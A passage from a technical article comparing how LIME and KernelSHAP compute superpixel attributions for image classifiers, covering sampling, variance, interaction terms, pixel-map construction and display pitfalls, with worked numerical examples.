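"KernelSHAP with default settings" is therefore as ambiguous a description as "LIME with default settings".

### Why pairs help

Covert and Lee proposed sampling each mask together with its complement. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the regression then depends on each pair only through a single number,

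$$\tfrac12\big(v(z) + v(\mathbf 1) - v(\mathbf 1 - z)\big),$$

if $v(\mathbf 0)$ is zero. This is the average of two effects: revealing the superpixels in $z$ when everything else is hidden, and revealing them when everything else is already visible.

For an interaction between two superpixels, $z_1z_2$, the formula gives

$$\tfrac12\big(z_1z_2 + 1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\big) = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 .$$

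The interaction has become two additive terms of one half each, the same split the Shapley value gives. Mayer and Wüthrich conclude that paired sampling gives the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features and the masks vary enough to determine all the coefficients. According to RDocumentation's page for the R package, the same holds for its sampled version.

The dog example needs only two pairs of complementary masks. The head alone scores 0.4 above the fully hidden image, and adding the head to the body and grass raises the score by 0.7, so the head gets the average, 0.55. For the body, the two effects are 0.1 and 0.4, which gives 0.25. If we replace the two complements with the grass alone and the head and body together, we still have four masks, but the head and body masks are no longer paired with their complements. The regression then returns 0.52 for the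 head, 0.22 for the body and 0.06 for the grass, even though the grass adds nothing to the score.

For 60 superpixels, the 120 masks that SHAP always includes form 60 pairs of a mask and its complement. These would be enough if the classifier had no interactions beyond pairs of superpixels, but interactions among more superpixels can make the result very wrong. Suppose the score is 1 if ten particular superpixels are all visible and 0 otherwise. Revealing one of the ten first adds nothing, and revealing it last adds 1, so each has an average of 0.5. These averages add up to 5, but the attributions must add up to 1, so the regression subtracts the excess of 4 equally from all 60 superpixels. Each of the ten gets about 0.43 instead of 0.1, and each of the other fifty gets about −0.07 instead of 0. Only masks that show at least two superpixels and hide at least two can correct this, which is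 why the library uses most of its samples on them.

Each pair takes two queries. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the variance for large samples, but they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single masks, so the paired version gets twice as many queries. With the same number of queries, whether pairing reduces the variance depends on the surrogate's errors. In the dog example, the surrogate with Shapley values predicts 0.15 too much for the head alone and also 0.15 too much for its complement, the body and grass. Pairing cancels errors like these, which have the same sign on both masks. If the errors have opposite signs, the second query mostly repeats the information from the first, and the variance doubles. Pairing therefore reduces the variance when the part of the errors that both masks share is larger than the part that has opposite signs.

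### Bias, variance and when to stop

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true value. Covert and Lee could not establish whether KernelSHAP's regression is unbiased when it uses sampled masks. Mayer and Wüthrich argue that, strictly speaking, it cannot be, because a random sample might contain the same mask over and over, and then the regression has no unique solution to average. Their argument applies to pure random sampling, whereas SHAP's procedure always includes the masks that keep a single superpixel, which are enough to determine every coefficient. Its estimates may still be slightly biased, because the regression divides by a matrix that depends on the sample.

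The bias matters little in practice. Covert and Lee also constructed an unbiased version, which replaces this matrix with its known exact value, and found that it has much higher variance. For an additive classifier, for example, the ordinary regression recovers the coefficients exactly from any sufficiently varied set of masks, but the unbiased version still has random error because the sampled outputs no longer match the matrix. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, also observe that biased estimators of this kind can perform much better than unbiased ones.

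The variance is the larger concern. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the errors of the sampled regression approach a normal distribution and, like LIME's, shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They checked the standard error formula on an artificial function with four players, using samples of 256 to 65,536 masks, each size repeated 1,000 times. The predicted errors were accurate even with 256 masks. The exact answer was available for comparison, though a problem this small, with only 14 masks besides the all-off and all-on ones, wouldn't need sampling in practice.

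Interactions among some superpixels can also cause errors in KernelSHAP's attributions for others. In another artificial example, with five players, the first two interact only with each other and the other three have a more complicated interaction. With 100 pairs of masks, KernelSHAP estimated the first player's value at −0.859, while the exact value is −0.815. Sampling random orders in which to reveal the players, each paired with its reverse, gave the exact value after one such pair. In a photograph, a complicated interaction between parts of the dog could therefore distort KernelSHAP's attribution for the sky, even if the sky's effect is additive.

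Each random order requires many queries, so this doesn't make random orders the better method overall. In a test with ten players, Mayer and Wüthrich found that an order and its reverse gave more precise estimates than a pair of masks. But the two orders took 20 queries and the pair of masks took 2, and KernelSHAP was more precise when both methods used the same number of queries.

Standard errors also make it possible to stop at the right time instead of fixing the number of masks in advance. The R package uses Covert and Lee's rule, which continues until

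$$\frac{\text{largest standard error}}{\text{largest attribution} - \text{smallest attribution}} < 0.005 .$$

If the attributions range from −0.05 to 0.15, the largest standard error has to fall below 0.001. A photograph with strong interactions between superpixels therefore gets more masks than one whose score is nearly additive. By default, the package draws 120 masks per round for 60 superpixels and stops after 100 rounds, even if the errors are still too large. It also returns the standard errors, which neither SHAP nor Captum reports for KernelSHAP. These errors measure only the noise from sampling masks.

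### How often to draw each size

If mask sizes are drawn in proportion to the kernel, the sampled masks need no further weights. Other distributions work as long as the regression divides each mask's kernel weight by its probability of being drawn. Musco and Witter (2025) proposed basing the distribution on leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how strongly one row of a table can influence the fitted coefficients.

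A mask's leverage depends on its weight and on how much information it provides about the differences between superpixels. A mask that keeps $k$ of the $d$ superpixels has $k(d-k)$ pairs in which one is visible and the other hidden. With 60 superpixels, that is 59 pairs if it keeps one and 900 if it keeps thirty. Multiplying the Shapley kernel by $k(d-k)$ gives $(d-1)/\binom{d}{k}$, so a mask's leverage is proportional to $1/\binom{d}{k}$. The $\binom{d}{k}$ masks of size $k$ therefore have the same total leverage for every $k$. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explains that sampling by leverage means drawing the size uniformly.

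Musco and Witter show that the number of masks needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of superpixels for the surrogate's weighted error to come close to the smallest possible. This guarantee is about the fit, so what it implies for the attributions depends on the classifier. If the classifier is nearly additive, the smallest possible error is tiny and the attributions must also be accurate. When superpixels interact strongly, even the best surrogate fits badly, and the attributions can have larger errors without violating the guarantee.

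Li and colleagues derive a third distribution by minimising the number of queries an unbiased estimator needs in the worst case. For Shapley values, the probability of size $k$ is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{k(d-k)}$, which lies between the other two distributions. The table compares all three for 60 superpixels.

| Probability of size $k$ | Share of masks that keep 1 or 59 | Share of masks that keep 24 to 36 |
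|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel, $\propto 1/(k(d-k))$ | 22% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, $\propto 1/\sqrt{k(d-k)}$ | 9% | 16% |
| Leverage scores, uniform | 3% | 22% |

All three differ greatly from LIME's coin flips, which give 91% of the masks a size between 24 and 36. The choice among the three affects SHAP's procedure less than it appears to in the table, because SHAP uses every mask of sizes 1 and 59 in any case, and only the distribution over the other sizes would change.

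### Adding interactions to the surrogate

If interactions cause the sampling error, a surrogate that includes them should reduce it. PolySHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, adds products of superpixels such as $z_1z_2$ to the regression and then divides each product's coefficient equally among its members:

$$\phi_j = b_j + \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{b_T}{|T|},$$

where $T$ runs over the groups of superpixels whose products are in the regression. For the dog, the surrogate can now match the classifier's formula exactly. The head has a coefficient of 0.4 and its product with the body has 0.3, so the head gets $0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55$. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the result approaches the Shapley values for any choice of products as the regression includes more of the possible masks.

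Adding products of mask variables to the regression increases the number of unknowns, and the regression needs at least as many masks as unknowns. For 60 superpixels, including all products of two variables brings the total to 1,830 unknowns, and also including all products of three brings it to 36,050.

Fumagalli and colleagues also found that paired sampling already provides the first of these improvements. If every mask comes with its complement, KernelSHAP returns exactly the same attributions as a regression that includes all products of two mask entries. This holds for any classifier, as long as there are enough masks to fit the larger regression. Mayer and Wüthrich had shown it only for classifiers without interactions among more than two superpixels. With paired sampling, the first gain therefore comes from adding products of three.

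The tests covered 15 prediction problems with 30 inputs each. The image problems had only 9 to 16 players, few enough to query every mask and calculate the exact Shapley values. One used a vision transformer with nine patches, and another used a ResNet-18 with 14 superpixels. The table shows the root mean squared error. All runs used paired sampling, and KernelSHAP drew mask sizes uniformly.

| Method | Transformer, 9 patches | ResNet-18, 14 superpixels, 1,590 queries |
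|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| PolySHAP, products of up to three | 0.005 | 0.003 |

KernelSHAP was clearly more accurate than random orders in both cases. Products of three made little difference for the transformer. For the ResNet, they reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 2.8, about as much as using 2.8 times as many masks would. But the transformer's image has only 512 possible masks, and the comparison used about half of them or more. Ordinary photographs have far more superpixels, so a full set of products of three would exceed any normal mask budget. Fumagalli and colleagues found only modest gains on problems with 60 or more players, where they could include just a small part of these products.

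### How many queries are enough

Li and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every classifier with a bounded score. Suppose the score never exceeds $C$ in absolute value. To keep the length of the error vector, over all the superpixels together, below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, their estimator needs at most

$$\frac{4\,d\,D\,C^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

queries. For Shapley values, $D = \big(\sum_{k=1}^{d-1} 1/\sqrt{k(d-k)}\big)^2$, which is 7.6 for 60 superpixels and never exceeds $\pi^2$. With a probability as the score, an error below 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 680,000 queries. Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem for LIME required $3\times10^{49}$ masks for the same tolerance, so this is a large step towards a usable number, although it is still about 300 times SHAP's default budget.

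Part of the gap comes from the score's zero point. Subtracting 0.5 from every output changes no Shapley value, but it halves $C$ and cuts the bound to about 170,000. Most of the rest arises because the bound assumes the worst case, in which every output is as far from zero as possible. If the centred outputs are typically about 0.2 from zero, the formula for the estimator's average error implies that 2,048 random masks give a typical error of about 0.012 per superpixel. This is small compared with an attribution of 0.1, but large enough to change the order of superpixels with attributions around 0.01.

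Li and colleagues use this analysis to derive Adalina, an algorithm that extends the idea of subtracting a constant. As it samples, Adalina learns a function whose Shapley values are all zero and subtracts it from the classifier's output. This makes the numbers it averages smaller, which reduces the random error without changing the Shapley values being estimated. Liu and colleagues' analysis of first-order efficiency concerns the leading part of this error as the number of samples grows.

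Adalina's memory use also grows only in proportion to $d$, whereas a regression has to store a $d$ by $d$ matrix. This helps in problems with many thousands of players, such as valuing individual training examples. For 60 superpixels, the matrix has just 3,600 entries, and nearly all the computation goes into querying the classifier.

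## Turning coefficients back into a pixel map

LIME and KernelSHAP return one number per superpixel, or about 60 for a typical photograph. A pixel map of a 299 by 299 image needs 89,401 values, one for each pixel.

### Looking up each pixel's coefficient

The segmentation algorithm has already stored a label map, an array the size of the image that holds each pixel's superpixel number. The last step looks up that number and copies the matching coefficient:

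```
for each pixel u:
    map[u] = coefficient[label[u]]
```

With KernelSHAP's coefficients for the dog photograph, each of the 1,000 head pixels gets 0.55, each of the 3,000 body pixels gets 0.25 and each of the 6,000 grass pixels gets 0.

Captum does the same lookup one superpixel at a time and calls the label map a feature mask. It starts with an array of zeros in the shape of the input. For each superpixel, it adds the coefficient to every entry whose feature mask value is that superpixel's number. Captum implements KernelSHAP as a subclass of LIME, so both methods share this code.

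A colour image has three values per pixel, but its feature mask usually has only one number per pixel. Captum uses that number for red, green and blue, so each channel gets the full coefficient. Captum's display function then adds the three channels together, so the head's 0.55 becomes 1.65. This doesn't affect the picture, because the function rescales the map before colouring it, but repeating the coefficient across channels triples any total a user calculates from the array. Captum can also return just the list of coefficients, which is safer for calculations.

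The lookup must use the same superpixel numbering as the masking. DIANNA's *Source code for kernelshap_image* appears to contain a mistake here. When it builds the masked images, it hides superpixel 12 if entry 12 of the mask is zero, but when it draws the map, it gives superpixel 12 the Shapley value at position 11. Each superpixel therefore gets the value of the one numbered before it. SLIC usually gives neighbouring superpixels consecutive numbers, so the result could look like a reasonable map shifted sideways. One way to catch such errors is to explain a function that returns the brightness of a single known superpixel and check that the map highlights that superpixel.

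### Copying or dividing by area

Copying gives every pixel its superpixel's full coefficient. The alternative is to divide the coefficient equally among the superpixel's pixels.

| Superpixel | Pixels | Copied value per pixel | Divided value per pixel | Sum of copied values | Sum of divided values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.00055 | 550 | 0.55 |
| Body | 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.000083 | 750 | 0.25 |
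| Grass | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole image | 10,000 | | | 1,300 | 0.8 |

On the copied map, a head pixel has 2.2 times the value of a body pixel. On the divided map, it has 6.6 times the value, because the head is also a third of the body's size. Only the divided map adds up to 0.8, the difference between the classifier's score for the photograph and for the fully hidden image. (With LIME's unpenalised coefficients, the divided map adds up to 0.964 instead.)

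A copied map shows how much each region matters as a whole, but calculations that add up pixels, such as the share of the attribution inside a box around the head, are better done on a divided map. The head's share of the total Shapley value is $0.55/0.8$, or 69%. Summing the copied map gives only $550/1{,}300$, or 42%, which makes the body look more important than the head.

Dividing by the number of pixels magnifies noise in small superpixels. Suppose a superpixel of 100 pixels has no effect on the score, but sampling error gives it a coefficient of 0.01. Its divided value is 0.0001 per pixel, which is higher than the body's. Giving each pixel an equal share is also an assumption, since the regression doesn't measure which pixels in the superpixel matter.

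*AttributionLab* (2023) calls the copied value an "averaged" attribution, but that description fits the divided value better. The paper is right that the value covers the whole segment, but the coefficient measures the combined effect of the segment's pixels, and no single pixel is responsible for an effect of that size.

### Metrics that rank pixels

Deletion tests hide pixels from highest value to lowest, so the result can depend on whether a map copies each superpixel's coefficient to all its pixels or divides it among them. Suppose a score is additive, and the dog's body contributes 0.25 with 3,000 pixels while its collar contributes 0.10 with 200. The copied map puts the body first, and the divided map puts the collar first. If the score drops only when a region is completely hidden, the two regions' remaining contribution averages 0.33 over the test with the body first and 0.26 with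 the collar first. A lower average is better, so the divided map gets the better result even though both maps come from the same coefficients.

Ties cause another problem. All 3,000 body pixels have the same value, so a sorting routine may order them by position in the array. A test that hides 100 pixels at a time would then hide the body from top to bottom, creating partly hidden superpixels that the regression never used. Hiding whole superpixels avoids this, but the test still needs to record how many pixels each step removes.

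These tests also put coarse maps at a disadvantage. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) ran a deletion test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and both LIME and KernelSHAP did worse than the paper's own method. In the examples, the LIME and KernelSHAP maps covered the important objects, a hockey puck and a bell, but also redundant areas around them. Hiding those areas adds to the number of deleted pixels without lowering the score much. Methods that give each pixel its own value also did worse than the paper's method, so superpixel size can't be the whole explanation.

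### What the display leaves out

By default, LIME's display function selects up to five superpixels with positive coefficients. It returns a picture and a mask for drawing their outlines. The option "hide_rest" turns everything outside the selected superpixels grey in the picture. DIANNA sets this option itself.

This display leaves out negative evidence. If a cat beside the dog lowers the "dog" score by 0.3, the cat gets no outline, just like a patch of irrelevant grass. The outlines also don't show the size of an effect, so a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.50 looks the same as one with 0.02.

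The limit of five can also make weak evidence look strong. If only two of 60 superpixels affect the score, sampling error will still give about half of the other 58 a small positive coefficient, and three of these will fill the remaining places. With a standard error of 0.0095, their coefficients would be around 0.02. In the dog example, LIME's unpenalised fit gives the grass a coefficient of 0.002, so the display selects all three superpixels, which make up the entire photograph.

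The limit can exclude evidence too. If the fifth and sixth superpixels have coefficients of 0.041 and 0.040, the display shows one and drops the other, although a new set of masks could easily reverse their order. Raising LIME's minimum-weight setting from its default of zero to about three standard errors would remove most chance selections, but any cutoff still separates near ties. The R package's *plot image* function also selects regions by a threshold on the coefficient, and either outlines them or covers the rest with a block of colour.

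VisuaLIME can select superpixels by the share of the image they cover. The example in its introduction sets coverage to 20%, with positive regions in green and negative ones in red. According to its source code, VisuaLIME splits that 20% equally between positive and negative regions. A photograph with strong positive evidence and very weak negative evidence can therefore show similar amounts of green and red.

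Colour can mislead even when the map shows both positive and negative coefficients. VisuaLIME's developers wrote the library partly because they found the original LIME's colouring "somewhat misleading". They report that a coloured segment's opacity depends on the highest value of any colour channel in that part of the image, not on the segment's coefficient. A bright patch of sky with a weak effect could therefore look more important than a dark animal with a strong one.

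A signed heat map, usually green for positive values and red for negative ones, keeps more of the information. Captum offers this as an option, but by default it shows absolute values in blue, so coefficients of −0.3 and 0.3 look the same.

Captum also rescales each map separately, so colours from different maps aren't comparable. Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification* explains a ResNet-18's logits for a photograph of a television and some chairs. The largest coefficient was 2.53 for the class "television" and 1.42 for "rocking chair", to which the network gave a probability of only 0.5%. But both maps show their most important segment in the strongest green, and both colour bars run from −1 to 1. To show the relative sizes of the effects, the maps would need a common scale in the units of the score.

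The rescaling also depends on area. Captum sorts the absolute pixel values, adds them up from the smallest, and finds the value at which the running total reaches 98% of the sum. Everything at or above that value gets the strongest colour. Suppose a scanned page has an identification code of 50 pixels with a coefficient of 0.55 and a letterhead of 6,000 pixels with 0.25, and every other coefficient is zero. The code contributes 27.5 of the 1,527.5 total, or 1.8%, so the cutoff is 0.25 and both regions look equally important. Setting the outlier percentage to zero makes the difference visible again.

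A blank map can also come from the settings. An older version of Captum's page *LIME* lists Lasso regression with a penalty of 1.0 as the default. With scikit-learn's Lasso, every coefficient is zero unless the covariance between some mask entry and the score exceeds the penalty. This covariance can't exceed 0.25 for a score between 0 and 1, so explaining a probability with that default would have produced a blank map for every photograph.

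### Why the map has no true pixel resolution

With 60 superpixels, the finished map has 89,401 entries but at most 60 different values. Enlarging the map or blurring it to hide the edges adds no information. Blurring makes the map look more detailed because the values change gradually within each superpixel, but the regression did not estimate those changes.

The blocks also limit how faithful the map can be to the classifier. *AttributionLab* tests attribution methods on networks with hand-set weights, so the relevant pixels are known. LIME passed the test at both of its settings with superpixels from Segment Anything, but failed at one setting with Felzenszwalb's method and at the other with quickshift.

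### Averaging over several segmentations

One way to get a finer map is to explain the same image with several different partitions and average the copied maps. With $T$ partitions, pixel $u$ gets

$$M_u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b^{(t)}_{\ell_t(u)},$$

where $\ell_t(u)$ is the pixel's superpixel in partition $t$ and $b^{(t)}$ holds the coefficients for that partition.

A strip of 300 pixels gives a simple example. The score rises by 0.6 when pixels 101 to 150 are visible, and each of these 50 pixels contributes equally. The first partition cuts the strip after pixels 100 and 200. The second cuts it after pixels 50, 150 and 250.

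| Pixels | First partition | Second partition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51–100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 101–150 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 151–200 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 201–300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither partition isolates the relevant pixels, but the average is highest on exactly those pixels. It also assigns 0.3 to neighboring pixels on both sides, even though they have no effect.

Averaging maps from different segmentations adds detail where their superpixel boundaries cross. Two algorithms that follow the same colour edges will produce similar superpixels, so averaging their maps adds little. The boundaries of shifted grids cross more often, but they also cut through objects.

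If each superpixel's coefficient is divided evenly among its pixels, KernelSHAP maps from different partitions can be averaged, and the pixel values will still sum to the model's output on the original image minus its output on the fully hidden image. This requires the fully hidden image to be the same for every partition, as it is when hidden superpixels are filled with a fixed colour. With LIME's mean-colour fill, the fully hidden image changes with the superpixels, so each map has its own total.

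Each partition also needs its own masks and queries, so ten partitions with 1,000 masks each take 10,000 queries. Splitting 1,000 masks among the ten partitions leaves only 100 for each regression, which has 61 unknowns. Under ordinary regression theory, with no penalty and equally noisy outputs, the average of these ten maps would have about 1.6 times the sampling error of a single map from 1,000 masks.

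Palatnik, for example, proposed EvEx for detecting cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. According to *MOXIE* (2026), EvEx uses a genetic algorithm to search for segmentation settings that do well on several criteria at once. It keeps the segmentations that no other beats on every criterion, runs LIME on each, and combines the explanations.

Other methods average over superpixels but start with pixel values from inside the network. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) describes one that averages these values within the superpixels of several segmentations, then combines the results in a weighted average. XRAI, according to *SWAG*, uses several overlapping sets of superpixels and widens each superpixel by a fixed amount. The detail in such maps comes partly from the network's gradients, which LIME and KernelSHAP don't use.

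*ShapBPT*, by Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, replaces the single partition with a tree in which each region splits into two smaller ones that follow the image's content. It divides the credit using the Owen formula, a version of the Shapley value for players arranged in nested groups. With a tree, the method can split important regions further while leaving irrelevant ones, such as the sky, whole, so it uses fewer queries on areas that don't matter.

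Averaging also hides disagreement between partitions. In the strip, pixels 51 to 100 get 0 from one partition and 0.6 from the other, so their average is 0.3, the same as if both had given 0.3. Showing the standard deviation at each pixel next to the average would reveal the difference. *MOXIE* avoids merging and looks for several alternative explanations of the same prediction.

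## Where the two methods give different answers

Given the same photograph and the same superpixels, LIME and KernelSHAP can return different maps because they differ in five parts of the calculation.

| Part | LIME (library default) | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Each superpixel kept with probability 1/2 | Mostly masks that keep very few or nearly all superpixels |
| Kernel | Cosine kernel, bandwidth 0.25 | Shapley kernel |
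| Penalty | Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | None in the final fit |
| Constraints | None | Exact on the original and on the fully hidden image |
| Value approached with more masks | Close to the Banzhaf value for 60 superpixels | Shapley value |
| Partition, replacement values, classifier, expansion to pixels | User's choice | Can be identical to LIME's |

The effect of each part shows up most clearly in examples small enough to query every mask, because they have no sampling error.

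### Changing one part at a time

The table below shows four calculations for three classifiers, each with three superpixels. The first classifier is the dog example. The second scores 1 only if all three superpixels are visible, and the third scores 1 if at least one is. The top row gives the drop in the score when one superpixel is hidden from the full image, which isn't a regression.

| Calculation | Dog: head, body, grass | All three needed: each | Any one enough: each |
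|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one superpixel | 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, cosine kernel, no penalty | 0.631, 0.331, 0.002 | 0.547 | 0.0004 |
| LIME, equal weights, no penalty | 0.55, 0.25, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.55, 0.25, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Replacing equal weights with the cosine kernel causes the largest changes. It raises the coefficients of the second classifier from 0.25 to 0.547 and lowers those of the third almost to zero, moving both towards the top row. With only three superpixels, the kernel gives most of the weight to the full image and to images with one superpixel hidden, so the fit largely describes the effect of hiding one region. If the bandwidth were reduced further, still with no penalty, the coefficients would converge to the values in the top row.

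The ridge penalty matters much less. With 1,000 masks, it lowers the second classifier's coefficients from 0.547 to 0.539.

With three superpixels, the Shapley kernel gives all six intermediate masks the same weight, so only the two constraints make KernelSHAP's result differ from that of the equally weighted regression. For the second classifier, the equally weighted surrogate predicts −0.25 for the fully hidden image and 0.5 for the original. KernelSHAP's surrogate must predict 0 and 1 for these images, so its three equal coefficients must add up to 1. With four or more superpixels, the Shapley kernel does not weight all intermediate masks equally, so the weights also affect the result.

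For the dog, switching from equal weights to KernelSHAP's weights doesn't change the attributions, because the only interaction is between two superpixels. Their product $z_1z_2$ adds to the score only when both are visible. The Banzhaf value credits the first superpixel when the second is already visible, which is true of half of all subsets. The Shapley value credits it when it is revealed after the second, which is true of half of all orders. The two values differ for a product of three superpixels, $z_1z_2z_3$. The other two are both visible in a quarter of the subsets, so each superpixel's Banzhaf value is 1/4, but a given superpixel is revealed last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

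### Larger patterns and more superpixels

An ordinary photograph has many more superpixels, so LIME's default kernel gives nearly the same weight to all the masks LIME samples. The table shows the coefficient of each superpixel in a pattern that counts only when all its parts are present, in an image of 60 superpixels. The values exclude the effects of sampling error, the ridge penalty and the SHAP library's selection of ten superpixels.

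| Superpixels in the pattern | LIME, default kernel | LIME, equal weights | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.063 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

For a pattern of three, adding 57 superpixels that have no effect on the score lowers LIME's default coefficient from 0.547 to 0.26. KernelSHAP's value stays at 0.333, because superpixels that never contribute don't change the Shapley values of the others. Making the partition finer can therefore change LIME's coefficients even for regions whose boundaries stay the same.

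For the pattern of five, each method gives a correct answer to a different question.

- LIME's 0.07 answers, approximately: if a coin flip decides whether each of the other superpixels is visible, how much does revealing this one raise the score on average?
- KernelSHAP's 0.2 answers: what is this superpixel's share of the difference between the original image's score and the fully hidden image's?
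- Hiding the superpixel from the original image lowers the score by 1, and neither method reports that number.

These differences can change the ranking of superpixels as well as the scale of the map. Suppose a dog's face covers five superpixels and contributes 0.9 only when all five are visible, while its collar is a single superpixel that always contributes 0.1. LIME's default fit gives each part of the face about 0.06 and the collar 0.1, so the collar ranks first. KernelSHAP gives each part of the face 0.18 and the collar 0.1, so the collar ranks below all five. Someone checking whether the classifier relies on collars would get opposite impressions from the two maps.

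How often the two methods give different answers depends on how many real predictions involve interactions among three or more regions. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang et al., 2025) reports that interactions between image regions become more complex as models grow and train on more data, and also when a prediction is wrong. If so, LIME and KernelSHAP should disagree more on large recent models than on the small networks used in many older experiments. They should also disagree more on wrong predictions, which are the ones people most want to explain.

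Attribution methods in general often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### When they agree

If each superpixel adds a fixed amount to the score, KernelSHAP and LIME without a penalty both return that amount, whatever the kernel. For example, without the interaction term, the dog's score is $0.1 + 0.4z_1 + 0.1z_2$, and both methods return 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

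The published formulas for linear models show the same agreement. For a model $f(x) = \sum_j w_jx_j + b$ with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the attribution $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. For LIME, Garreau and Mardaoui obtain the sum of $w_u(x_u - r_u)$ over a superpixel's pixels. If the replacement value $r_u$ is the pixel's average over the dataset, adding up Lundberg and Lee's attributions within the superpixel gives exactly the same number. (Lundberg and Lee set the intercept to $b$. For the attributions to add up to the score, it has to be the score of the average image, $b + \sum_j w_j\mathbb{E}[x_j]$, which equals $b$ only if the second term is zero.)

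This agreement depends on which score the user explains. Suppose a classifier's logit is −3 with everything hidden, and each of three superpixels adds 2. If the user explains the logit, both methods give every superpixel 2. If the user explains the probability, the sigmoid makes the superpixels interact. The probability rises from 0.05 to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95 as the superpixels appear one by one. Each superpixel then gets 0.330 with LIME's default kernel, 0.342 with equal weights and 0.302 with KernelSHAP.

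### Different questions to the classifier

The two methods also send the classifier different images. With 60 superpixels, the chance that one of LIME's random masks hides exactly one or two of them is about $1.6 \times 10^{-15}$. LIME queries the original photograph, but almost never a slightly altered one. Its defaults for images therefore don't fit the common description, repeated by Chen and colleagues, that LIME perturbs the input "only slightly".

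Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives about a third of its kernel weight to masks that hide or keep only one or two superpixels, split equally between nearly complete and nearly empty images.

The choice of images matters if masking itself lowers the classifier's score. Suppose the score is 1 when the dog's head is visible and no more than two of the 60 superpixels are hidden, and 0 otherwise. Only the untouched photograph scores 1 among LIME's images. It shows every superpixel, so the regression can't separate the head's effect from that of the other superpixels, and all of LIME's coefficients are close to zero.

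The exact Shapley value of the head is 0.05, because the head gets credit only if it is one of the last three superpixels to appear. The other 59 superpixels get 0.016 each, or 0.95 in total, for keeping the image complete enough to recognise. KernelSHAP's map therefore marks the head as three times as important as a patch of sky, even though hiding the head destroys the prediction and hiding the patch has no effect.

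With 60 superpixels, reusing LIME's masks and outputs for KernelSHAP and changing only the regression weights works badly. Among 1,000 of LIME's masks, about 103 keep exactly 30 superpixels and about 4 keep exactly 20. The Shapley kernel gives all possible masks of size 20 together slightly more weight than all those of size 30, so the 4 masks would together count for more than the 103. The fit would depend on a few unusual masks, and the sample would include no masks that keep almost none or almost all of the superpixels, which are the sizes the kernel weights most.

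### Lundberg and Lee's comparisons

Lundberg and Lee compared the methods in three experiments in 2017. The first measured how many queries each method needs to explain two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one feature in each tree, they plotted the estimates from KernelSHAP, LIME's open-source implementation, and revealing the features in random orders. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every number of queries.

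KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than sampling random orders to reach a given accuracy, particularly when Lundberg and Lee regularised the regression. They used a debiased lasso, although their theorem requires a regression without a penalty. A lasso suits the second tree especially well because 97 of its features have no effect.

LIME's estimates could differ significantly from the Shapley values. LIME approaches a different quantity, so more queries would not close the gap, and the gap does not show that LIME was less efficient. The experiment shows that KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values efficiently for two trees, with one input each.

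In the second experiment, 52 people responded to the story of the three men who earned \$5. Another 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if neither, then divided credit for the score of 2. Here too, the most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's.

These stories can't show that people prefer Shapley values to Banzhaf values, because neither story involves an interaction among more than two inputs. In the sickness story, the Shapley values and LIME with equal weights both give each symptom 1. In the profit story, both give \$3, \$2 and \$0. LIME's kernel changes these answers. With the cosine kernel that LIME uses for images, each symptom would get −2.99, and the three men would get about \$1.92, \$0.92 and −\$0.03.

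The −2.99 closely matches the 3-point rise in the score, from 2 to 5, when one symptom disappears, but it looks absurd as a share of the original score of 2. Participants had to assign credit, a task that favours a method that divides a total. A method's agreement with people on such a task also doesn't show whether its attribution maps are faithful to an image classifier, whose behaviour the participants never saw.

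Only the third experiment used images. Lundberg and Lee took a small convolutional network, already trained on MNIST handwritten digits, from earlier work on DeepLIFT. They used each method to choose which 20% of the pixels to mask to make the network classify an 8 as a 3, and measured the change in log-odds on 20 random images. They gave KernelSHAP and LIME 50,000 samples each. To improve LIME's performance, they replaced its superpixels with single pixels over the digit.

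They concluded that the results supported using better estimates of SHAP values. Giving both methods the same number of samples makes this comparison fairer than most, but 50,000 queries is about 50 times LIME's default. Treating each pixel as a separate feature is also feasible for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, but not for a photograph. The experiment therefore has little bearing on maps made from 60 superpixels and a few thousand queries.

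### A benchmark on photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) scores LIME and KernelSHAP on the same photographs with much more recent code. The paper proposes new ways of passing a network's output back through its layers and uses LIME and KernelSHAP only as baselines, so there is no obvious reason to expect a bias towards either. The test uses three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and 565 photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level outlines of the objects.

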